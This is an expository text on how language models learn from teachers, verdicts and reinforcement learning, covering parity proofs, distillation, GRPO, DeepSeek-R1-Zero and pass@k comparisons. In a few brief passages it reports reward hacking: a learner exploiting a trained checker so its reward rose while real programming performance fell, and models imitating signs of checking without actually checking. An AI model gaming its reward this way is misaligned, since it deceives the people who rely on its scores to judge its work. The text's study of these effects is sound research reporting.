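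A teacher who shows the steps reports that positions 1 and 4 hold an even number of 1s, that positions 5 and 7 hold an odd number, and that the total is therefore odd. Each result depends on only two earlier values. With 32 bits and 16 secret positions, a learner that sees only answers must choose among about 601 million possible sets of positions. A learner that also sees the first partial result can start by finding the right pair out of 496.

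Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, tested this on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network learned the 32-bit problem easily with partial results, but without them it had learned nothing about the problem after more than two million training steps. They also cite an experiment with a similar result in ordinary arithmetic, in which a model adding eight-digit numbers reached more than 99 percent accuracy when trained with the intermediate calculations and about 35 percent without them.

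The failure occurs because the gradient, averaged over all inputs, barely depends on which positions are secret. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) builds on a proof of this. If there are N possible sets of secret positions and G limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights, the variance of the gradient across those sets is at most G²/N. With 64 bits and 32 secret positions, N is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸, so the gradient hardly points towards the right set, and small numerical errors can swamp the remaining signal.

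The answers contain enough information to find the secret positions. Kim and Suzuki note that Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, can find them from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of bits. It succeeds because it combines examples, whereas the network learns from an average over them. The proofs of failure also apply only to certain kinds of gradient training. Other researchers have shown that a network trained on a few examples at a time can learn parities if it starts from specially constructed weights.

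When the loss includes the partial results, Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer can learn any parity of this kind in a single gradient update, if the input is long enough and there are enough examples. The network's design helped a lot, because it included a fixed function that turns the average of two bits into their parity. The network had to learn only which two earlier values to combine at each step.

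They also trained networks on 64-bit inputs with 32 secret positions. A network trained only on answers stayed at chance. One that built on its own partial results made some progress but never solved the problem, because early mistakes corrupted the later steps. It succeeded once they added a filter that blanked out later steps until the earlier ones had become informative. The loss still compared every partial result with the true one, so the teacher still supplied the process knowledge.

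### Putting a price on process knowledge

Wies and colleagues extend the result from parity to every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Any such computation can be written as a circuit of simple logic gates, each depending on a few earlier ones. If a teacher labels the output of every gate, a simple network can learn the whole computation efficiently. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these problems cannot be learned efficiently from answers alone. A teacher who can label every gate already has the complete method, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a few hints would work as well.

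Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, ask how many examples the learner needs. They treat the teacher as a single fixed rule that reads everything written so far and adds one token. Applying the rule T times produces the working and then the answer. The learner knows a set of candidate rules that includes the teacher's. The VC dimension D measures how rich this set is. It is the largest number of inputs on which the candidate rules can produce every pattern of yes and no.

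If the examples contain only answers, the number needed can grow in proportion to D × T. Joshi and colleagues show that D × log T is enough if the examples include worked steps. For D = 10 and T = 1,000, the two formulas give 10,000 and about 100. Both omit constants and the desired accuracy, so they indicate how the requirement grows rather than how many examples to collect.

Later work removed the remaining dependence on length. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved that a learner who sees the steps needs no more examples for long chains than a fixed number set by the candidate rules and the desired accuracy. With answers only, almost any rate of growth between none and proportional to T can occur, depending on the rules. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, then showed that reproducing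 an entire chain without a single wrong token takes about as many examples as learning to predict one token. The required number is at most proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the error rate the learner may have, δ is the chance that training fails to achieve it, and d plays the part of the VC dimension for rules with more than two possible outputs. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) looks for simple and efficient algorithms that achieve such rates.

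The length of a chain stops mattering because the same rule produces every token. A 1,000-step chain gives the learner 1,000 examples of that rule, while the final answer alone gives only one.

The saving in computation can be even larger than the saving in examples. Joshi and colleagues consider rules that take a weighted sum of the last d bits and write 1 if the total is high enough. About d² examples are enough to learn such a rule from answers alone, however long the chain. But if certain learning problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no algorithm can find an accurate rule from those answers in a reasonable time. If the teacher also shows its steps, standard methods for solving systems of inequalities find one quickly.

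These theorems assume that the teacher never makes a mistake, that the learner could in principle represent the teacher's rule, and that the teacher shows the process it really used. Hanneke and colleagues contrast a mathematician's polished proofs with the false starts, test cases and abandoned approaches that led to them. Textbooks mostly contain the polished proofs, so a student who copies them learns more about how to present a proof than how to find one.

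### What imitators fail to pick up

In early 2023, several groups trained open language models on ChatGPT's output, and the results suggested that this was a cheap way to match ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that such training improved a model's style and ability to follow instructions, but not its factual accuracy, coding or problem solving.

Snell's doctoral thesis, *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (2026), draws on the same work and describes imitators with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, trained on up to 150 million tokens. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the imitators' replies to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. Yet training on 100,000 ChatGPT replies to requests of all kinds did not improve scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. When asked to compare two learning algorithms, the best imitator gave an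 overview, a numbered list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its content was wrong. Starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

A likely reason is that the teacher's style appears in every reply while any particular fact appears in very few, so a network can reduce its loss quickly by learning the style. Imitation worked much better when the teacher's examples concentrated on one task. For example, training only on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in Natural Questions greatly raised accuracy on that test. In related experiments, Snell reports that training on one narrow task brought out abilities that otherwise appeared only in models pre-trained with more than 90 times as much computation.

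The early imitators learned mainly from finished replies. Developers have since trained many smaller models on the long written reasoning of larger ones. The findings on parity are a reason to expect this to work better, because the targets now include intermediate results, but a student can also learn to write "let me check that" without checking anything.

Copying a teacher that is still learning raises a different difficulty. Suppose a program learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, changing its weights over a million rounds of practice. We then train a transformer on a record of all the program's moves and freeze the transformer's weights. The transformer may play as well as the program did at the end of the record. But to keep improving as the program would, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of further changes to the program's weights without changing its own.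 That is far more than we should expect from a fixed transformer, which would have copied the program's skill but not its learning procedure.

This argument depends on the limits of real computers. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would eventually find the learning program. Real language models can also pick up a pattern from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning, and it can replace a small number of training steps. A developer could also save what the model works out in context and train the model on it. The whole system would then keep learning, but only because the developer had added a learning procedure that the model had not acquired by imitation.

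### Students that outdo their teachers

A student can nevertheless become better than everyone it copies. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. One model's training data included only games between players rated 1000 or below, and other models had limits of 1300 and 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of the record without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

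Zhang and colleagues then measured each model's rating over 300 games against a chess program. The models limited to 1000 and 1300 reached about 1500, but only at a very low temperature, where the model nearly always plays its highest-probability move. The model limited to 1500 did not outperform its teachers.

A small example shows how this can happen. Two players face positions with five possible moves, only one of which is good. One player always finds the good move in half of the positions, the other always finds it in the other half, and each picks at random elsewhere. Each is therefore right 60 percent of the time, since a random pick succeeds one time in five. A model that matches their combined play gives the good move a probability of 0.6 in every position, and each bad move 0.1. It is right 60 percent of the time, like its teachers, if it draws its moves from those probabilities,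 but it is right every time if it always plays the most likely move.

Zhang and colleagues prove that when every teacher responds to the same kinds of position, a model that exactly reproduces the average of their responses cannot beat the best teacher. Sampling at a low temperature turns that average into a majority vote. This can improve even on a single teacher who usually plays well but sometimes moves at random. In the chess models, most of the benefit came from a small share of positions, probably those where a blunder would decide the game.

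The vote works only if the teachers make different mistakes. If most players at a certain level make the same mistake, that mistake becomes the most likely move. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 1500 model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. A vote also cannot find a good move that none of the players favours over its alternatives.

Distillation can give a single network most of the accuracy gained by averaging several. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech recognition networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights. One such network identified 58.9 percent of short stretches of speech correctly, and the average of all ten identified 61.1 percent. A single student trained to match the average reached 60.8 percent. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes earlier work on "born-again" networks,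 in which a student could outperform its only teacher even though both had the same design.

A student's prior knowledge can also make up for a poor teacher. Suppose a weak model labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 20 percent of them wrong at random. A large pre-trained model may already represent the difference between praise and criticism, so it mainly needs the labels to identify that difference as the one the task is about. If it relies on this difference, it matches the labels best by giving the correct label a probability of 80 percent. It can then be right every time by choosing the more probable label. A network without this prior knowledge might have to memorise the labels one by one, including the wrong ones.

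Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this kind of training, called weak-to-strong, in 2023. Their stronger models generally outperformed the weaker ones that had supplied the labels. A student's prior knowledge protects it less against consistent errors than against scattered ones. If the weak model calls every sarcastic review positive, the student can learn to do the same, because the errors form a regular pattern.

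Weak-to-strong training doesn't use a more capable teacher, but the student's advantage comes from pre-training on text by many capable people. In the chess experiments, it came from combining the games of many players. A student can beat each of its teachers in these ways without discovering anything absent from all its sources.

### Learning from corrections in words

A teacher can also comment on a student's attempt and leave the student to correct it. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained models to make better use of such comments. A student model attempts a problem, and an automatic check determines whether the answer is right. If it is wrong, a teacher model explains what went wrong without revealing the answer, and the student tries again.

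The teacher does not have to be more capable than the student, and can be the same model. It has an advantage because it sees a reference solution or software test results that the student cannot see. Klissarov and colleagues checked whether teachers were revealing the solutions and found signs of this in an average of 0.3 percent of cases.

During training, the student received a reward of 1 if it solved the problem within the permitted number of attempts and 0 otherwise. This reward is outcome feedback, so this part of the training goes beyond response matching. Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, on mathematics problems and then tested it with a teacher on other subjects. For comparison, they trained the same model with one attempt per problem and no comments.

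| Test with a teacher | Original model | Trained with one attempt | Trained with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 20.47 | 20.47 | 23.56 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 33.33 | 32.77 | 37.03 |
| Linguini (linguistic puzzles) | 42 | 42.35 | 56 |
| Average | 31.93 | 31.86 | 38.86 |

The benefit also carried over to tasks without a teacher. Across ten tasks that take several turns, including games and puzzles, the average score rose from 46.92 to 51.65, while training with one attempt left it at 46.54. The model's score rose from 75 to 87.5 on mazes but fell from 21.33 to 18.67 on code editing.

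Part of the change may be that the trained model repeats wrong answers less often. On one hard differential equation, the original model gave the same wrong answer after each correction, while the trained model kept revising its answer until it was right. A problem counts as solved if any permitted attempt succeeds, so a model that stops repeating itself has more chances to solve it, even if it is no better at using the comments.

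Klissarov and colleagues then asked whether the student could replace the teacher. In this version, the student also learned to predict the teacher's comments, a form of response matching. It had to do so from the attempt alone, without the reference solution that informed the teacher's comments. In use, the model attempted a problem, criticised its own attempt and tried again, all without a reference solution.

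This self-critic performed better than a model that received comments from a teacher with access to the solution. But the comments it learned from were shaped by reference solutions, so its ability to criticise itself depended on answers supplied during training. Whatever it works out while revising is also lost when the conversation ends.

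## Learning from being told right or wrong

A learner can also improve through reinforcement learning, which uses rewards for the learner's own actions instead of a teacher's responses or comments. With outcome feedback, the reward depends only on whether the final answer was right.

### From a verdict to a change in the weights

A verdict contains no response to copy, so training has to use the learner's own attempts. A widely used method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO:

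1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. Training raises the probability of the answers that did better than average and lowers the probability of the others.

The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage:

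Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose two answers out of eight are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The weights then move in the direction

(1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ ln π(yᵢ | x),

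where G is the size of the group and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model gives answer yᵢ to question x. This is the gradient from response matching with a weight in front. A right answer acts like a teacher's response that counts 1.73 times, and training pushes the model away from each wrong answer with a weight of 0.58.

Take the small network that had to complete "2 + 3 =" and gave "5" a probability of 0.3. If it writes "4" four times, "5" twice and "6" twice, one step of size 1 has this effect:

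| Token | Times written | Advantage of each | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | −0.58 | −0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 2 | +1.73 | +0.43 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.58 | −0.14 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

A step of the same size towards a teacher's "5" raised the probability of "5" to 0.56. This method needs the network to write "5" first, but the teacher's answer would have helped even if the network never wrote it.

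An answer may contain thousands of tokens, and each gets the same advantage. If a correct solution includes useless steps, training makes those steps more likely too. Training distinguishes useful steps from useless ones only over many attempts, because useful steps occur more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

As safeguards, GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can shift the model's probabilities and penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself.

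### When every attempt fails

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the average. Every advantage is therefore 0, and the verdicts teach the model nothing. The same happens when all eight are right. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often a group contains both kinds of answer. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance is

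1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that a group of eight is informative |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% |

A single success in a group of eight attempts has a larger advantage, about +2.65, but at a success rate of 0.001 the model needs about 1,000 attempts, or 125 groups, for each success.

Long chains of reasoning make this worse. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,024 attempts. Learning from outcomes is therefore practical only if the model already succeeds occasionally, or if it can practise on easier problems first.

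### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of outcome feedback without worked steps. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, started with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters. Developers usually train a base model on example solutions before reinforcement learning, but the researchers skipped that stage because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might restrict what the model tried. They called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

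The model had instructions to write out its reasoning and then its answer, but none on how to reason. A program compared its answers to mathematics problems with reference answers and ran its code against test cases. The model received one reward for passing these checks and another, with equal weight, for using the required format. In each training step it wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

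Guo and colleagues tracked the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average for human competitors. Taking the model's most common answer from several attempts at each question raised accuracy to 86.7 percent.

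The model's reasoning also became much longer, although no reward depended on length. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a five- to sevenfold rise in words such as "mistake", "check" and "however". Longer answers would contain more of these words anyway, so the count overstates the change in behavior. The timing of the word "wait" is better evidence of that change. It hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000.

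The developers' choices still affected the result. At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The model also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made it hard to read but did not reduce the model's reward.

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain such a large gain. The later model DeepSeek-R1, which had several further stages of training, solved 75 percent of problems from the 2025 AIME. The competition was held after the developers had finished collecting the base model's training text.

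### What the base model already had

The 5.3 million right-or-wrong verdicts contained at most one bit each, or about two-thirds of a megabyte in total. The model had been pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. This comparison does not limit how much the model could improve, because computation can add to what a learner gets from its data. But nearly all the model's knowledge of mathematics, including how people write solutions, must have come from pre-training.

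Guo and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that the base model had seen a great deal of written reasoning. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained answers from OpenAI's models, so it may have learned indirectly from more capable systems. To test how much this mattered, they applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After this training, it scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions. Exposure to the long reasoning of such models was therefore not essential, though Qwen2-Math-7B, too, had learned from mathematical text written by people.

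The arithmetic game Countdown shows more directly what a base model contributes. A player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the same reinforcement learning to train two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on this game. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 percent and Llama only about 30 percent.

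From the start, Qwen showed four useful habits more often than Llama did: checking results, abandoning approaches that fail, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if it appears in some successful attempts, and Llama rarely showed any of the four.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained Llama on a small number of solutions that showed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, it matched or exceeded Qwen. It did equally well when every example solution reached a wrong answer. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens did not help, so longer answers alone could not explain the gain.

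The example solutions came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more capable model. They demonstrated a way of working but did not provide right answers, and the checker indicated only whether an answer was right. Gandhi and colleagues got a similar improvement when, instead of these solutions, they used 8.3 million tokens based on ordinary mathematical web pages that showed the same habits, although a larger model had selected and rewritten the pages.

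In a still more controlled test, *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) trained a small model on arithmetic with 11 relabelled numbers. In some problems, the model had to find the result of applying several operations to a given starting number. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. It could work forwards through the operations or backwards from the result. For example, if an unknown number is multiplied by 3 and increased by 4 to give 10, working backwards gives 10 − 4 = 6 and then 6 / 3 = 2.

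Some versions of the model saw only forward solutions in their initial training, some saw only backward ones, and others saw a mixture. They then practised on longer problems with outcome feedback:

| Solutions in initial training | Accuracy after outcome feedback |
|---|---|
| Forward only | About 60% |
| Backward only | About 50% |
| Both, chosen at random | At least 95% |

The versions that had seen both methods learned which one suited each kind of problem and made fewer mistakes in carrying it out. The versions with a single method got better at the problems it suited but never discovered the other. These runs lasted 500 to 1,000 steps on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger model with more practice might discover a method it had not seen.

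### Judging answers or judging steps

A checker could judge each step instead of only the final answer. The learner can then see where it went wrong, but the checker has to understand the steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) had scoring models pick the best of 500 solutions to a mathematics problem. Models trained on verdicts about steps did better than models trained on verdicts about outcomes, at every amount of training data tested. One problem with judging only outcomes is that faulty reasoning can still produce the right answer.

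Jia, Rakhlin and Xie argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) that judging only the final outcome of an attempt can provide almost as much useful information as judging each step. They prove that if the recorded attempts cover the relevant choices well enough, learning from outcomes needs more data by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps.

A learner may be able to judge individual choices from final scores alone, roughly as a shopper can work out the price of each item from the totals of enough different baskets. If ten independent steps each offer two choices, there are 1,024 complete routes but only 20 choices to evaluate, so the learner may not need to try every route.

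A polynomial factor can still be large. If it grew with the square of the length, a 100-step problem could need 10,000 times as much data. In a theorem from *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a model learning to check n-step reasoning needs about n / ln n times as many examples if it sees only outcomes, which is about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The two theorems are compatible because this factor is well within what Jia and colleagues allow.

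Neither result guarantees that ordinary training will succeed. In the parity problem, the answers contained enough information to find the secret positions, but gradient training failed to find them. The coverage assumption is also hard to meet when a model almost never takes the right steps.

Jia and colleagues also show how to turn verdicts on outcomes into verdicts on steps. Suppose a model completes a half-written solution correctly in three out of ten attempts. After one more step, it succeeds in six out of ten. That step raised the estimated chance of success by 0.3, which can serve as the step's reward. This method doesn't require anyone to understand the step, but the model has to make many extra attempts.

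Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek tried training a model to judge individual reasoning steps, but abandoned the approach. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether a given step was correct. They also expected the reasoning model to find ways to get high scores from the judge without reasoning well.

### Few or unreliable verdicts

Checkers make mistakes, but training can still work if the mistakes are occasional and random. Suppose a checker reverses 20 percent of its verdicts at random. A right answer then gets a reward 80 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent of the time, so right answers still get more reward on average.

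Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested a harsher kind of error by replacing the reference answers to some problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answers, so the checker rejected every correct solution to them. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science even when 70 percent of the reference answers were wrong. Llama models did worse once half were wrong, and so did Qwen models on problems about graphs (networks of points and links), which are less common in pre-training text.

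Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave models only eight training problems. A small Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved for about 300 steps and gained 29.7 percentage points on a separate mathematics test. A Llama model reached its highest training reward after 55 steps but gained only 10.8 points. They had selected problems that each model solved between one and 15 times in 16 attempts, so the models could already solve all of them some of the time.

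The Llama model seems to have memorised answers. Another language model judged that much of the working behind its correct mathematics answers did not support them. Training a Llama base model on 43,500 examples of explicit reasoning before reinforcement learning made it much better at learning from eight problems. Training it on only the final solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. Besides the reasoning examples, it needed a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text to improve when 70 percent of the reference answers were wrong.

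Weak verdicts were enough mainly for models that already had suitable process knowledge. Rahman and colleagues cite reports that random rewards sometimes work as well as correct ones. So when a model improves under poor verdicts, the information in those verdicts may contribute little.

### Hints for problems out of reach

When a model never solves a problem, a teacher can supply the first correct solution. Cai and colleagues had five models attempt each training problem up to 256 times. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 to 43 of the problems that a model had solved rarely or never. A teacher model wrote solutions to these problems, and the learner trained on the solutions before returning to reinforcement learning.

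A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If the attempts are independent, its success rate could be as high as about 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even at that rate, more than nine in ten groups of eight attempts would contain no success, so a few worked solutions could avoid a lot of fruitless practice.

After training the models, Cai and colleagues gave each one 256 attempts at every test problem. Training with hints raised the share of problems solved at least once by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This result is relevant to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning lets models solve anything new. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed to solve a problem, the models trained with hints solved 226.

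The benefit was uneven, and for Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly better on two of the three tests. Some of the starting scores were surprisingly low. One 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled for reasoning solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt, while Guo and colleagues report 55.5 percent for an earlier and smaller distilled model. The test conditions may have held some models back, so part of the gain could come from adapting to those conditions. The experiment also changed which practice problems were used when it added hints, so it does not isolate the teacher's effect.

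A learner can write some hints for itself. In *Self-Improving Large Language Models via Progressive Experience Evolution*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models extract general lessons from their successes and failures, and kept a lesson only if it improved results on a separate set of problems. They then trained the models to answer without the lessons as they had answered with them, before starting ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO. This reduced how often all eight of a model's answers to a problem were wrong. The final models scored about 1.2 percentage points higher on average than models trained with GRPO alone. No teacher wrote the lessons, but an outside checker's verdicts determined which attempts counted as successes and which lessons were kept.

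A small model can still learn far more from a capable teacher than from being told whether its own answers are right. Guo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0 percent on the 2024 AIME. The same base model scored 72.6 percent after training on solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had generated.

### Where the verdicts come from

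The program that compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers with the reference answers could not solve an AIME problem. But its feedback still came from outside the model, and it depended on people who may have been more capable than the model. They had to solve the mathematics problems to provide the reference answers, although the model never saw their working.

Other checkers rely less on existing solutions. Tests can pass a program that nobody has written before, although the tests themselves have to be right. For some of DeepSeek-R1's programming data, a language model wrote the tests, and DeepSeek discarded any that a known correct program failed. A formal proof checker needs only the rules of logic and the statement to be proved. Guo and colleagues left proofs out of their training because they had no dependable way to judge proofs in ordinary language.

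They also used a trained model as the checker when training for helpfulness. The reward kept rising as performance on programming problems fell. The learner had found answers that the checker scored highly for the wrong reasons. A checker therefore has to keep rejecting bad answers as the learner gets better at making them look good.

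## Telling better inference from better scores

Training made DeepSeek-R1-Zero about five times as accurate on AIME problems. It may have learned to solve problems that had been beyond it, or perhaps it could already solve most of them in occasional attempts and training made those successes routine. Researchers call the second change sharpening. It moves probability onto answers the model already tends to give, without adding new ones. To tell the two apart, they let the base model try each problem many times.

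### Counting problems solved at least once

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model's pass@k score on a test is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems. With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy, while a large k shows how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

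Nobody knows p, so researchers sample n answers, count the c right ones and estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. Suppose two of ten answers are right and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.02. After training, it solves the first with probability 0.95 and never solves the second.

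| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.260 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.508 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.638 | 0.500 |
| 64 | 0.863 | 0.500 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.500 |

Ordinary accuracy nearly doubles, although the trained model can no longer solve the second problem. The base model overtakes it at the fourth attempt.

### The base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after training with outcome feedback on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the base models caught up and usually passed them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the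 problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

They also followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through its training. The scores are percentages:

| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
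| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps improved scores on practice problems and new ones about equally. The next 300 added 16.4 points on the practice problems but only 3.2 on the new ones. Much of the later training therefore probably taught the model to solve those particular problems. Meanwhile, pass@256 fell on both sets.

The base models also solved almost all the problems that their trained versions solved. One base model solved 23 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Of about 50 programming problems, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

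Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. With distillation, however, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions scored well above its base model at every k.

Their own figures contain some exceptions. Of the six training algorithms they compared, three scored above the base model on new problems at k = 256, with 69.2, 69.2 and 69.7 percent against 69.1. These gains are tiny, as are several of the losses.

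### Where the gain comes from

Every test limits how many tokens an answer may contain, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. A model can therefore raise its score by reaching an answer sooner. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) separated this from other effects on the score in 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which were developed from models that already wrote long reasoning.

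Accuracy is the share of answers that the model finishes, multiplied by its accuracy on those. Suppose a base model finishes 60 percent of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30 percent. After training it finishes 90 percent and gets 60 percent of those right, for a score of 54 percent. Yang splits the gain of 24 points as follows:

- Finishing: (0.9 − 0.6) × 0.6 = 18 points.
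- Reliability: 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 6 points.

Yang then takes out a third part, called reach, which covers problems on which the base model finished all eight answers and got them all wrong. Because eight failures can be bad luck, Yang subtracts whatever the base model scores on problems where the trained model failed all eight times.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82 percent of the change in scores came from finishing answers within the limit. Giving the base models more tokens had much the same effect. On one group of problems, the trained models scored 68 percent at 4,000 tokens and the base models 44 percent, but the base models reached 80 percent with 64,000. For 16 of the trained models, the base model already finished nearly all its answers within the limit used in training. On physics problems, these 16 gained an average of 3.2 points from reliability and 0.2 from finishing.

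Reach never added more than 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. For 121 of them, Yang first gave the base models more attempts, and they solved 87 of the problems within another 56 tries. Another 22 cases disappeared when both models answered again, and nine differed only in how the models had written the answer, which left three. Two of the other 23 cases also held up, for a total of five out of 144, or 3.5 percent.

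However, the definition of reach is strict. If a base model never solves a problem but leaves even one of its eight answers unfinished, the trained model's success counts towards finishing or reliability rather than reach. Such problems accounted for between a tenth and a third of the gain. Yang had a language model identify the decisive step in 57 of these successes and look for it in the base model's answers. It found the step in 56, so the base models had apparently written the necessary step without reaching a right answer.

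In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual token choices that account for the difference between a base model and its trained version. They had the two models write answers together, sampling from the base model where both preferred the same next token and using the trained model's choice where they disagreed. The models disagreed at about 4 percent of positions, or roughly 250 times per answer.

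| Method, on 120 AIME problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Base model with the trained model's choices at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The combination recovered about nine-tenths of the gain. Just starting with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered about a third, although the word contains no mathematics. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule hurt performance, even though the trained model used that word often. Most of the trained model's choices were ordinary changes of wording, and the benefit came from making the right one in the right place. A single such choice can redirect everything the base model writes afterwards.

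In a larger run with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6 percent of the problems, the trained model 61.4 percent and the combination 67.5 percent. The combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model might be due to chance. Training had apparently taught the model useful choices while reducing the variety of its answers, so the trained model's pass@256 can understate what it learned. Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that training created solutions the base model could never have written.

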